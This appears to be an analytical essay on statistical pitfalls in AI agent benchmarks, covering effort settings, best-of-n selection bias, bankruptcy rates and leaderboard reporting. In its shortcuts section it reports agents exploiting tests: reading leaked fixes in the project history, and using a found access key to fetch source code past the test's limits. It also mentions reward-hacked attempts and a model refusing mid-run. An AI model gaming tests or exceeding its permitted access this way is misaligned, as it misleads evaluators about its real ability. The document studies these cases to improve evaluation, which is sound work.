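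The nearest case is in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, where Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did surprisingly badly at max effort, so the company ran it again at other settings. The model did much better at high effort, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At max, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high and compacted its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suggests that the agent earned less at max because it forgot more.

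That explanation is plausible, but the post gives no run counts or spreads. The comparison also favours high effort because Andon Labs looked further after an unexpectedly poor max result, and results picked out for being poor are more likely than usual to be unlucky. Fresh runs at both settings would remove this bias. Testing the memory explanation would also require changing how often the agent compacts while keeping its effort fixed.

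*PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train language models, offers the same explanation for a similar result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 15.5 ± 0.4 at low effort, 19.7 ± 8.3 at medium and 17.2 ± 0.84 at high, and used almost twice as many tokens at high as at medium. If the ± is a standard deviation, each setting would need 12 runs for medium's 2.5-point lead over high to exceed even one standard error. A newer model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored higher at high effort than at medium. The models could really differ, or the first result could have been luck.

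### Limits, scaffolds and shortcuts

A limit on steps can make extra reasoning a disadvantage. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercial models on computer tasks with a 20-step limit. Raising effort from low to high helped five models and made no clear difference to four. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, with a 95% interval for the drop of 7.7 to 13.5 points. In 91.9% of its failed rounds at high effort, it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of steps. The drop is too large to be noise, but a test with a higher limit might not reproduce it.

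Comparing different models on the same benchmark can't reveal what effort does. Across the ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to have lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.70, perhaps because weaker models reason at greater length. Within a single model, more effort helped in five cases and hurt in one.

Time limits also affect comparisons of effort settings. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) compared five settings of one model on 50 circuit-design tasks. Between two hours and six, the pass rate rose by ten percentage points (five tasks) at max and six points (three tasks) at xhigh, but not at all at the three lower settings. A two-hour limit would therefore understate the benefit of the highest settings, though the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because they rest on so few tasks.

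In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token limit itself from one million to ten million, which improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. These results don't contradict the studies in which higher effort failed to help, because a token limit determines how many tokens an agent may use, while an effort setting affects how quickly it uses them. Under a tight limit, a high-effort agent may have to stop before it finishes, even if it would do better with a higher limit.

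More effort can also hurt for reasons unrelated to limits. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks where an agent had to notice a problem nobody had assigned, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort, it wrote 26% more output tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, and read less of the shared workspace where the problem could be found.

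The scaffold can change the result too. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy under one scaffold but not under another. When Chen and colleagues varied only the scaffold in CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse than in the benchmark's own minimal scaffold. An effort comparison made in one of these scaffolds might therefore not hold in another.

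Some gains from higher effort come from shortcuts. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the project history could contain the correct fix, which GPT-5.6 Sol read on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as at low effort. In Agents on Rails, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash first scored 37% at max effort because it found an access key and used another model to fetch the project's source code. After the testers blocked this, it scored 17%, compared with 12% at default effort. More runs of the original tests would not have exposed either problem.

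### How to tell the explanations apart

A *crossed design* tests every effort setting under every version of another condition, such as a tight and a generous token limit. Suppose a tester makes ten runs in each cell of this invented example, and single runs have a standard deviation of $4,000:

| Token limit | Low effort | High effort | Advantage of high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | $8,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
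| Generous | $8,000 | $11,000 | $3,000 |

The standard error of each advantage is about $1,800, so neither is significant alone. The *interaction*, which is the difference between the two advantages, is $6,000 with a standard error of about $2,500, so it is significant. Two testers who each used a different one of these limits would report opposite results, and both might attribute the disagreement to noise.

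Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size. It also requires four cells instead of two, so the total is four times as large. Logs can help testers decide which conditions to cross. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), for example, separates attempts that reached its limit of 100 actions from those in which the agent quit. If high-effort runs often stop at the limit, the tester should vary the limit as well as the effort setting.

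Testing both settings on the same tasks keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. It solved eight tasks only at high and five only at xhigh. A *sign test* uses just those 13 tasks, since the others favour neither setting. If the settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

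Sun and colleagues emphasise that the agent often fails at higher effort on tasks it solved at lower effort. Chance alone would cause this, because each of those tasks ran once per setting. If a task has a 50% success rate at both settings, the agent will solve it at the lower setting and fail it at the higher one a quarter of the time.

Sun and colleagues checked this on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, which has four runs per task and setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four higher-effort runs failed. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. Even with four runs, a task with a 16% success rate at both settings would count as lost a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that such losses occurred at rates comparable to chance.

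If two settings are run on the same world seeds in a business simulation, a sign test would ignore the size of each difference in final balance, so it could favour a setting that usually earns slightly more but sometimes goes bankrupt.

A *trend test* uses the order of the settings. For three settings, it calculates two quantities from their mean scores:

linear trend = high − low

curvature = low − 2 × medium + high

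If low, medium and high effort average $6,000, $8,000 and $7,000, the linear trend (high minus low) is $1,000 and the curvature (low plus high, minus twice medium) is −$3,000. With n runs per setting and a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors of these estimates are σ√(2/n) and σ√(6/n). For ten runs per setting and a standard deviation of $4,000, they are about $1,800 and $3,100, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Detecting true curvature of that size with 80% power would take 84 runs per setting.

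Gains that level off also produce negative curvature, so it doesn't prove that high effort hurts performance. To claim that medium is better than high, a tester needs to compare the two directly.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a crossed design with a trend test. Two coding agents analysed data from a word game at three effort levels. The design crossed these with two tasks, two target metrics per task, three ways of splitting the data and two amounts of training data, for 144 runs in total. Higher effort clearly increased token counts and code length, but scores seemed to improve on only two of the four metrics.

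The analysis treats each agent separately because "high" effort doesn't mean the same thing for both agents. For each agent, task and target metric, every effort level has six planned runs, which is enough to estimate an average trend. But each configuration ran only once, so the design can't fully separate noise from interactions between effort and the data. Running each configuration twice would allow a direct estimate of the noise.

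A benchmark also needs room for scores to improve. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software tasks. On one task, the model scored 29 out of 31 at every level, losing both points to errors in the scoring program. With those errors fixed, every level had a perfect score on both tasks. The identical failures helped expose the errors, but the test couldn't show whether more effort helps because every level reached the maximum score.

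### Showing each model at its best setting

Listing each model at its best-scoring effort setting introduces *selection bias*, because the highest of several averages is likely to be high partly by luck. Suppose a model performs equally well at five settings and is run five times at each. If single runs have a standard deviation of $4,000, each average has a standard error of about $1,800. The highest of the five averages will exceed the true mean by 1.16 standard errors on average, or about $2,100. With three settings, the excess is about $1,500.

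If a model is ranked by the highest of its averages at five effort settings, and an equally good rival is tested at only one, the first model will rank higher five times in six, because any of the six averages is equally likely to be the highest. The bias is smaller when one setting is clearly better than the rest, since luck then has less influence on which setting is chosen. Taking the best single run instead of the best average causes a larger bias of the same kind.

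The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of runs and score it on another. The tester makes five runs at each of the five settings, picks the setting with the highest average, and then makes new runs at that setting on new world seeds. Only the new runs count towards the published score. Five new runs add a fifth to the total cost if a run costs the same at every setting. The tester might still pick the wrong setting, but the new runs give an unbiased score for the one they picked. Every model should get the same number of settings and selection runs, and the tester shouldn't switch settings after seeing the new results.

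Fixing the setting in advance takes fewer runs. Always using the highest setting, as AutoVend does, avoids selection bias but can put a model at a disadvantage if that setting makes it forget more or run into a limit. Listing every setting in a separate row avoids having to choose one, but selection bias returns if readers pick each model's best row and treat its score as unbiased.

A policy that chooses the effort setting for each task can look better than a fixed setting because it gets more attempts. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest if a check finds that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% at fixed top effort to 88.6%, but it allowed two attempts where the fixed setting had one. When they allowed two attempts for both on DeepSWE, the policy saved money but didn't solve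 more tasks. Sol succeeded 76.8% of the time with the policy, at an average cost of $3.80 per task, and 79.9% of the time with xhigh effort throughout, at $6.04. The policy also needs a reliable check and a task that can be restarted, and an agent running a shop for a year can't restart the year after going bankrupt.

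## Which number should a leaderboard report?

CEO-Bench, a simulated 500-day software startup, ranks models by the best of three runs at their maximum effort setting. Each run starts with $1 million and is scored by the cash left at the end. Ranking the models by their median final balance or by how long they survive changes the order.

### One startup, several rankings

The table below shows four of the sixteen models in the current results. The published table gives only each model's best balance. But because a bankrupt run ends with nothing, the number of bankruptcies limits how high the mean and median can be.

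| Model | Best run | Mean | Median | Bankruptcies | Mean days survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63M | $4.21M to $8.42M | up to $12.63M | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31M | $3.77M | $0 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40M | $0.80M to $1.60M | up to $2.40M | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37M | $0.12M to $0.37M | up to $0.37M | 0 of 3 | 500 |

Two of Sol's runs went bankrupt, so its mean is a third of its best balance and its median is zero. One Fable 5 run went bankrupt and another ended with $12.63 million. Its remaining run finished between those two, so the table gives ranges for Fable 5.

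These four models rank in the same order by mean as by best run, because even Fable 5's lowest possible mean is above Sol's. By median, Sol ranks below Qwen, which kept some cash in every run. By mean days survived, Fable 5 is fifth of the sixteen models and Sol is eleventh.

Survival alone is a poor goal. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but they lost at least 63% of their starting money in every run. Their best runs ended with about $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000, respectively.

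The benchmark's comparison of the top models' strategies also uses only their best runs. In its best run, Sol gained customers faster than its rivals and then wound the business down, with no customers left by day 420. Its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. The best run alone can't show whether rapid growth made the company rich in that run, bankrupted it in the other two, or did both.

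### Why some reports say $47 million

Some press reports give Fable 5 a score of $47.15 million, which comes from the June 2026 version of the benchmark. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 published that version's full results table in *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026). The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives the same leading scores.

| Agent | Best run, June | Bankruptcies, June | Best run, later | Bankruptcies, later |
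|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15M | 0 of 2 | $12.63M | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.78M | 0 of 3 | $2.40M | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.30M | 2 of 3 | $0.03M | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.42M | 0 of 3 | $0.37M | 0 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | $15.76M | not given | $15.76M | not given |

The revision reversed one of the main findings. In June, three models beat the rule-based program, and in the later version none does.

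Luck alone probably doesn't explain the drop. All 13 models in the June table also appear in the later one, and 11 of them did worse there in their best run (or in their longest, if every run went bankrupt). If only chance separated the two versions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time. Bankruptcies were about as common in both versions (20 of 38 runs, then 22 of 39), so the main change is in how much the successful runs earned.

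The cause is unclear from the figures. The rule-based program has the same score to the dollar in both tables, as it would if the simulator hadn't changed. But the old score may have been copied over without a new run, or the simulator may have changed in ways that affect only actions the program never takes. A different scaffold could also lower the models' scores without affecting the program's.

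In June, Chen and colleagues noted that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8 instead. The $47.15 million therefore came from both models. According to Mercor, which runs the APEX-SWE coding test, Anthropic later re-released Fable 5 with a new safety classifier that blocks more requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. Its score on that test fell by about ten points, to 54.8%.

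Even if the later CEO-Bench runs used the re-released model, that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 also did so much worse. Until someone finds out what changed, it would be a mistake to compare June scores with later ones, or to read the drop as a loss of ability.

### What the best of three measures

The June results show how far a best run can be from a typical one. Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million in the best of its three runs and never went bankrupt. Chen and colleagues reported that only Fable 5 finished above the $1 million starting balance more than once, so Opus 4.8's other two runs ended with $1 million or less. Its median was at most $1 million, and its mean was between $9.3 million and $9.9 million.

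A model's best run overstates its average run by an amount that depends on the spread of scores and the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85σ above the true mean. The range from the lowest to the highest of the three runs is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs of runs. The average gap between two runs is 2σ/√π, so the average range is 3σ/√π, or about 1.69σ. Because the distribution is symmetric, the highest run is on average half that range above the true mean.

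| Number of runs | Average excess of the best run over the true mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

A developer can therefore raise a model's best-run score just by running it more often. Best-run scores are also unfair to models with fewer runs. In June, Fable 5 had two completed runs while its rivals had three. If scores are normally distributed, having one fewer run would have lowered its expected best score by about 0.28σ.

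Best-run scores also favour erratic agents. Suppose agent A has a true mean of $6,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000, while agent B has a true mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $4,000. A is better on average, but the best of three runs averages about $6,850 for A and about $8,400 for B.

The best-of-three score is also less repeatable than a mean. If single-run scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of three has a standard deviation of 0.75σ across tests, compared with 0.58σ for the mean of three. Bankruptcies can make the best run much less stable. If an agent makes $11 million a third of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt, its best of three is $11 million in 70% of tests and zero in the other 30%.

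A tester who really wants to know the expected best of three should make more than three runs and average the best score over every possible set of three. For five runs, this average gives a weight of 0.6 to the highest score, 0.3 to the second highest and 0.1 to the middle one. The agent with final balances of $11,000, $7,000, $7,000, $5,000 and $0 has an estimated best of three of

0.6 × $11,000 + 0.3 × $7,000 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $9,400

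This is the same measure for every agent, however many runs each has made, although more runs still make it more precise.

### No bankruptcies in three runs

Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three of its runs, but it might still go bankrupt often. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

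p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a bankruptcy | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

For 20 or more runs, 3/n is a good approximation. The bound for Qwen applies only to the one simulated world where all three runs took place.

We can learn just as little about a model's true bankruptcy rate from one or two bankruptcies in three runs. The two-sided 95% interval for that rate is 1% to 91% for Fable 5, which went bankrupt once, and 9% to 99% for Sol, which went bankrupt twice. If their true rates were one-third and two-thirds, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 32 runs of each model.

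Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in all three of its runs and Qwen in none, but even this result, the most extreme, isn't conclusive. If the two models were equally likely to go bankrupt and three of their six runs failed, the same model would account for all three failures one time in ten. Grok's runs lasted an average of only 36 days, which is much better evidence of a difference than the bankruptcy counts.

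### Three agents, each best at something

The choice of summary can decide the ranking even when every run is public. These three invented agents have five runs each:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final balances | $0, $0, $0, $12,000, $23,000 | $0, $5,000, $7,000, $7,000, $11,000 | $4,500, $5,000, $5,500, $6,000, $6,500 |
| Mean | $7,000 | $6,000 | $5,500 |
| Median | $0 | $7,000 | $5,500 |
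| Geometric mean | $0 | $0 | $5,450 |
| Worst run | $0 | $0 | $4,500 |
| Best run | $23,000 | $11,000 | $6,500 |
| Bankruptcies | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The mean matters to someone who will run many businesses and add up the proceeds. It is also MerchantBench's stated target, the expected final score. But one run can dominate the mean. Without its $23,000 run, agent A would average $3,000 and come last.

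The median describes a typical run. It doesn't show how bad the worse half of the runs is, so if agent B's $5,000 run had also gone bankrupt, its median would still be $7,000. With few runs, the median can also jump between clusters. For example, an agent that goes bankrupt a third of the time will have a median of zero in 26% of three-run tests.

A confidence interval for the median needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each run has at most a 50% chance of falling below the true median and at most a 50% chance of falling above it. The interval from the lowest to the highest of n independent runs therefore contains the true median with a probability of at least 1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ. This minimum is 75% for three runs, 94% for five and 97% for six.

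The *geometric mean* multiplies the n balances together and takes the nth root. It suits an owner who puts all the money back into the business each year. Suppose a business doubles its money in half of years and loses 60% of it in the other half. Its average yearly multiple is 1.2, but a good year and a bad year together multiply the money by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, a loss of about 11% a year.

A single bankruptcy makes the geometric mean zero. That is correct for an owner who has staked everything, but it leaves no way to rank agents that all sometimes fail. Replacing each zero with a small sum doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the sum chosen. Agent B's geometric mean is about $1,220 if bankruptcy counts as $1 and about $3,060 if it counts as $100.

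A lower quantile, such as the balance that 90% of runs exceed, matters to an owner who can't afford a bad year, but estimating it takes many runs. Five runs have only a 41% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 runs. The worst observed run is not a substitute, because it tends to get worse as the number of runs increases.

For a business simulation, the mean is the best headline number because it measures how much money an agent is expected to make. The number of bankruptcies should appear beside it, since agents A and C differ far more in risk than you can tell from their means. Any best-run score should go in a separate column, labelled with the number of runs it was chosen from.

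### Passing once and passing every time

Benchmarks with a pass or fail result often use two other measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can test three proposed fixes and keep the one that works, while pass^3 suits a company that needs the same job done correctly every day.

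If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is the fraction of sets of k attempts that contain at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An unbiased estimate of pass^k is the fraction of sets in which every attempt succeeds, C(c, k)/C(n, k). Four successes in five attempts give an estimated pass@3 of 100% and an estimated pass^3 of 40%.

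These measures work best when a benchmark has many tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) added pass@3 "for coverage" and pass^3 "for reliability" to its coding leaderboard, which has about 100 tasks. Averaged over tasks, they can separate agents with the same success rate. For example, an agent that always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest scores 50% on both, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3.

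A business simulation is a single task, so three runs can only give estimates of 0% or 100% for pass@3 and pass^3. If success in CEO-Bench means finishing with more than $1 million, Sol's one success gives a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 0%. If its true success rate is one in three, its true pass@3 is 70% and its true pass^3 is 4%. Three successes out of three would also be weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 37%, and therefore a pass^3 of only 5%, could produce them.

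### When one success is enough

A model's best run is the right evidence for whether it can do something at all. In a test of whether a model can break into a protected computer system, one genuine success shows that it can, however many attempts failed. A low average score can also understate the risk, because an attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

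The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that measures what models could achieve with better scaffolds or supervision. Fable 5's $12.63 million run shows that the model can reach that sum under those conditions. If the other runs failed for reasons a developer can fix, the best run may be a better guide to next year's agents than the mean.

The best final balance can understate how much a model is able to make. In the later version of CEO-Bench, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. A tester interested in capability should therefore also report the highest balance reached during a run.

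A low best score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all three of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% per attempt, by the same formula as for bankruptcies. A tester would need about 285 attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with ten attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

The best of several runs is also a useful score only if users can retry in practice. An attacker can discard 99 failed attempts and a programmer can discard two bad fixes, but a company that uses an agent to run a real business can't run the same year three times and keep the best result. That company shouldn't expect the agent to match its best of three simulated runs.

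### What a results table should contain

The following invented entry shows what a leaderboard could publish for each agent:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model X, version of November 3, high effort, benchmark's own scaffold 1.2 |
| Final balances | $0 (bankrupt on day 212), $4,000, $5,000, $6,000, $7,000, $8,000 |
| World seeds | Six, one run on each, the same for every agent |
| Mean | $5,000, 95% interval $2,000 to $8,000 |
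| Standard deviation of single runs | $2,800 |
| Bankruptcies | 1 of 6, 95% interval 0.4% to 64% |
| Exclusions | One run restarted after a server failure on day 40 |
| Plan | Six runs per agent, set in advance |
| Cost | $1,900, including the abandoned run |
| Tier | Not separated from Models Y and Z |

The individual balances matter most, because readers can calculate any summary from them. Andon Labs's MMM-Bench page lists the profit and number of sales for each of the fifteen businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first and Claude Fable 5.2 second by mean, median and best business, but Fable 5.2 ranks last by worst business because one of its businesses lost $503. The company's Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard gives only an average and an undefined ± for each model, so readers can't make the same comparison.

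Individual results also help readers find errors. In the June CEO-Bench table that 金融界 reprinted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived an average of 282.3 ± 136.0 days over three runs, and its longest run lasted 500 days. Those figures can't all describe the same three runs. If one run lasted 500 days, the other two must have averaged about 173, and the standard deviation would be at least 154.

The entry should define every ±. The later CEO-Bench table labels its figures as standard deviations, which is much clearer than an unlabelled ±, but readers still have to work out which formula produced Fable 5's 461.7 ± 54.2 days. Two of the three runs lasted the full 500 days, so the bankrupt one must have ended on day 385. The standard deviation of those three numbers is 54.2 if we divide by the number of runs, and 66.4 if we divide by one less, as is usual when estimating from a sample. The second figure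 is 22% larger, though the difference would be trivial with 500 runs.

Exclusions can change a score as much as extra runs can. Snorkel AI excludes attempts in which the agent *reward-hacked*, or passed by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. To keep the comparison fair, the company had to drop 12 of the 100 tasks with one attempt per task, but only five with three attempts, because more tasks then had a clean result for every model.

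Removing hacked attempts is reasonable, but it can inflate the score of an agent that cheats when it is stuck. Suppose an agent honestly solves 40% of tasks, cheats on another 40% and honestly fails the rest. Its score is 67% if the tester removes the hacked attempts and 40% if they count as failures. The table should therefore show how many runs the tester removed, why, and whether the tester replaced each one. Fable 5's refusal in June is similar because a customer whose agent refuses to continue would not treat the year as missing data.

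A leaderboard should give the model's version, the dates of the runs and the share of requests that went to a substitute, because the model's name isn't enough to identify the agent. Mercor's results show that a model can score ten points lower under the same name, and in the June CEO-Bench runs another model answered some of the requests. The leaderboard should also give the effort setting and scaffold, because changing either can reorder the models. It should list the world seeds so that readers can pair the runs and see how many worlds the result covers.

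Reported costs should cover every run, because a buyer who needs three attempts to get one good result has to pay for all three. CEO-Bench lists the cost of each model's best run, which was $265 for Fable 5 and $153 for Sol in the later version. Those figures may overstate the average cost per run, since runs that go bankrupt early usually cost less.

Reporting the planned number of runs or the stopping rule lets readers check that testers didn't stop when their preferred model was ahead. Grouping agents into tiers keeps readers from treating small gaps as real differences. If a table must use numbered places, it can give each agent a range of ranks instead.

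Readers should also know who could block publication. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, begins its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. If developers can block unfavourable reports, the published ones will be more favourable overall than the full set, even if each is accurate.

### Publishing runs without a ranking

Most items in the table cost nothing extra, because the tester already has the balances, seeds, settings and bills. Only the narrower intervals and firmer tiers require more runs, and long runs are expensive. Snorkel AI needed tens of thousands of long attempts for its expanded leaderboard, and warned readers not to try the same themselves.

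A tester with a small budget can also test fewer models. The later CEO-Bench table used 48 runs for 16 models. The same number would give four models 12 runs each, which would halve the smallest difference detectable between two of them. Twelve runs each of Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 would cost about $9,200 at the published costs of their best runs.

If even that is too expensive, the tester should publish the runs and withhold the ranking. Three runs per model can show that an agent is able to make $12 million, that it sometimes goes bankrupt, or that it fails in the first month in every run. These findings are useful even when the tester can't tell which of two similar models is better. The tester can list the models alphabetically, plot each run as a dot, and state that the order of most pairs is unknown.

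Even when a table lists every run, some readers will sort it by the highest number, and journalists will probably report a winner. But they will at least see the other runs. If the CEO-Bench table had listed all three of Sol's balances ($11.3 million, $0 and $0), few readers would have mistaken $11.3 million for Sol's usual result.

Publishing the score of every run also lets other groups add to the sample later. If one group publishes three runs, another using the same model version, scaffold and rules can add three more on new seeds, giving the six needed for a 97% confidence interval for the median. Two published best scores can't be combined this way because they leave out the results of the other runs.
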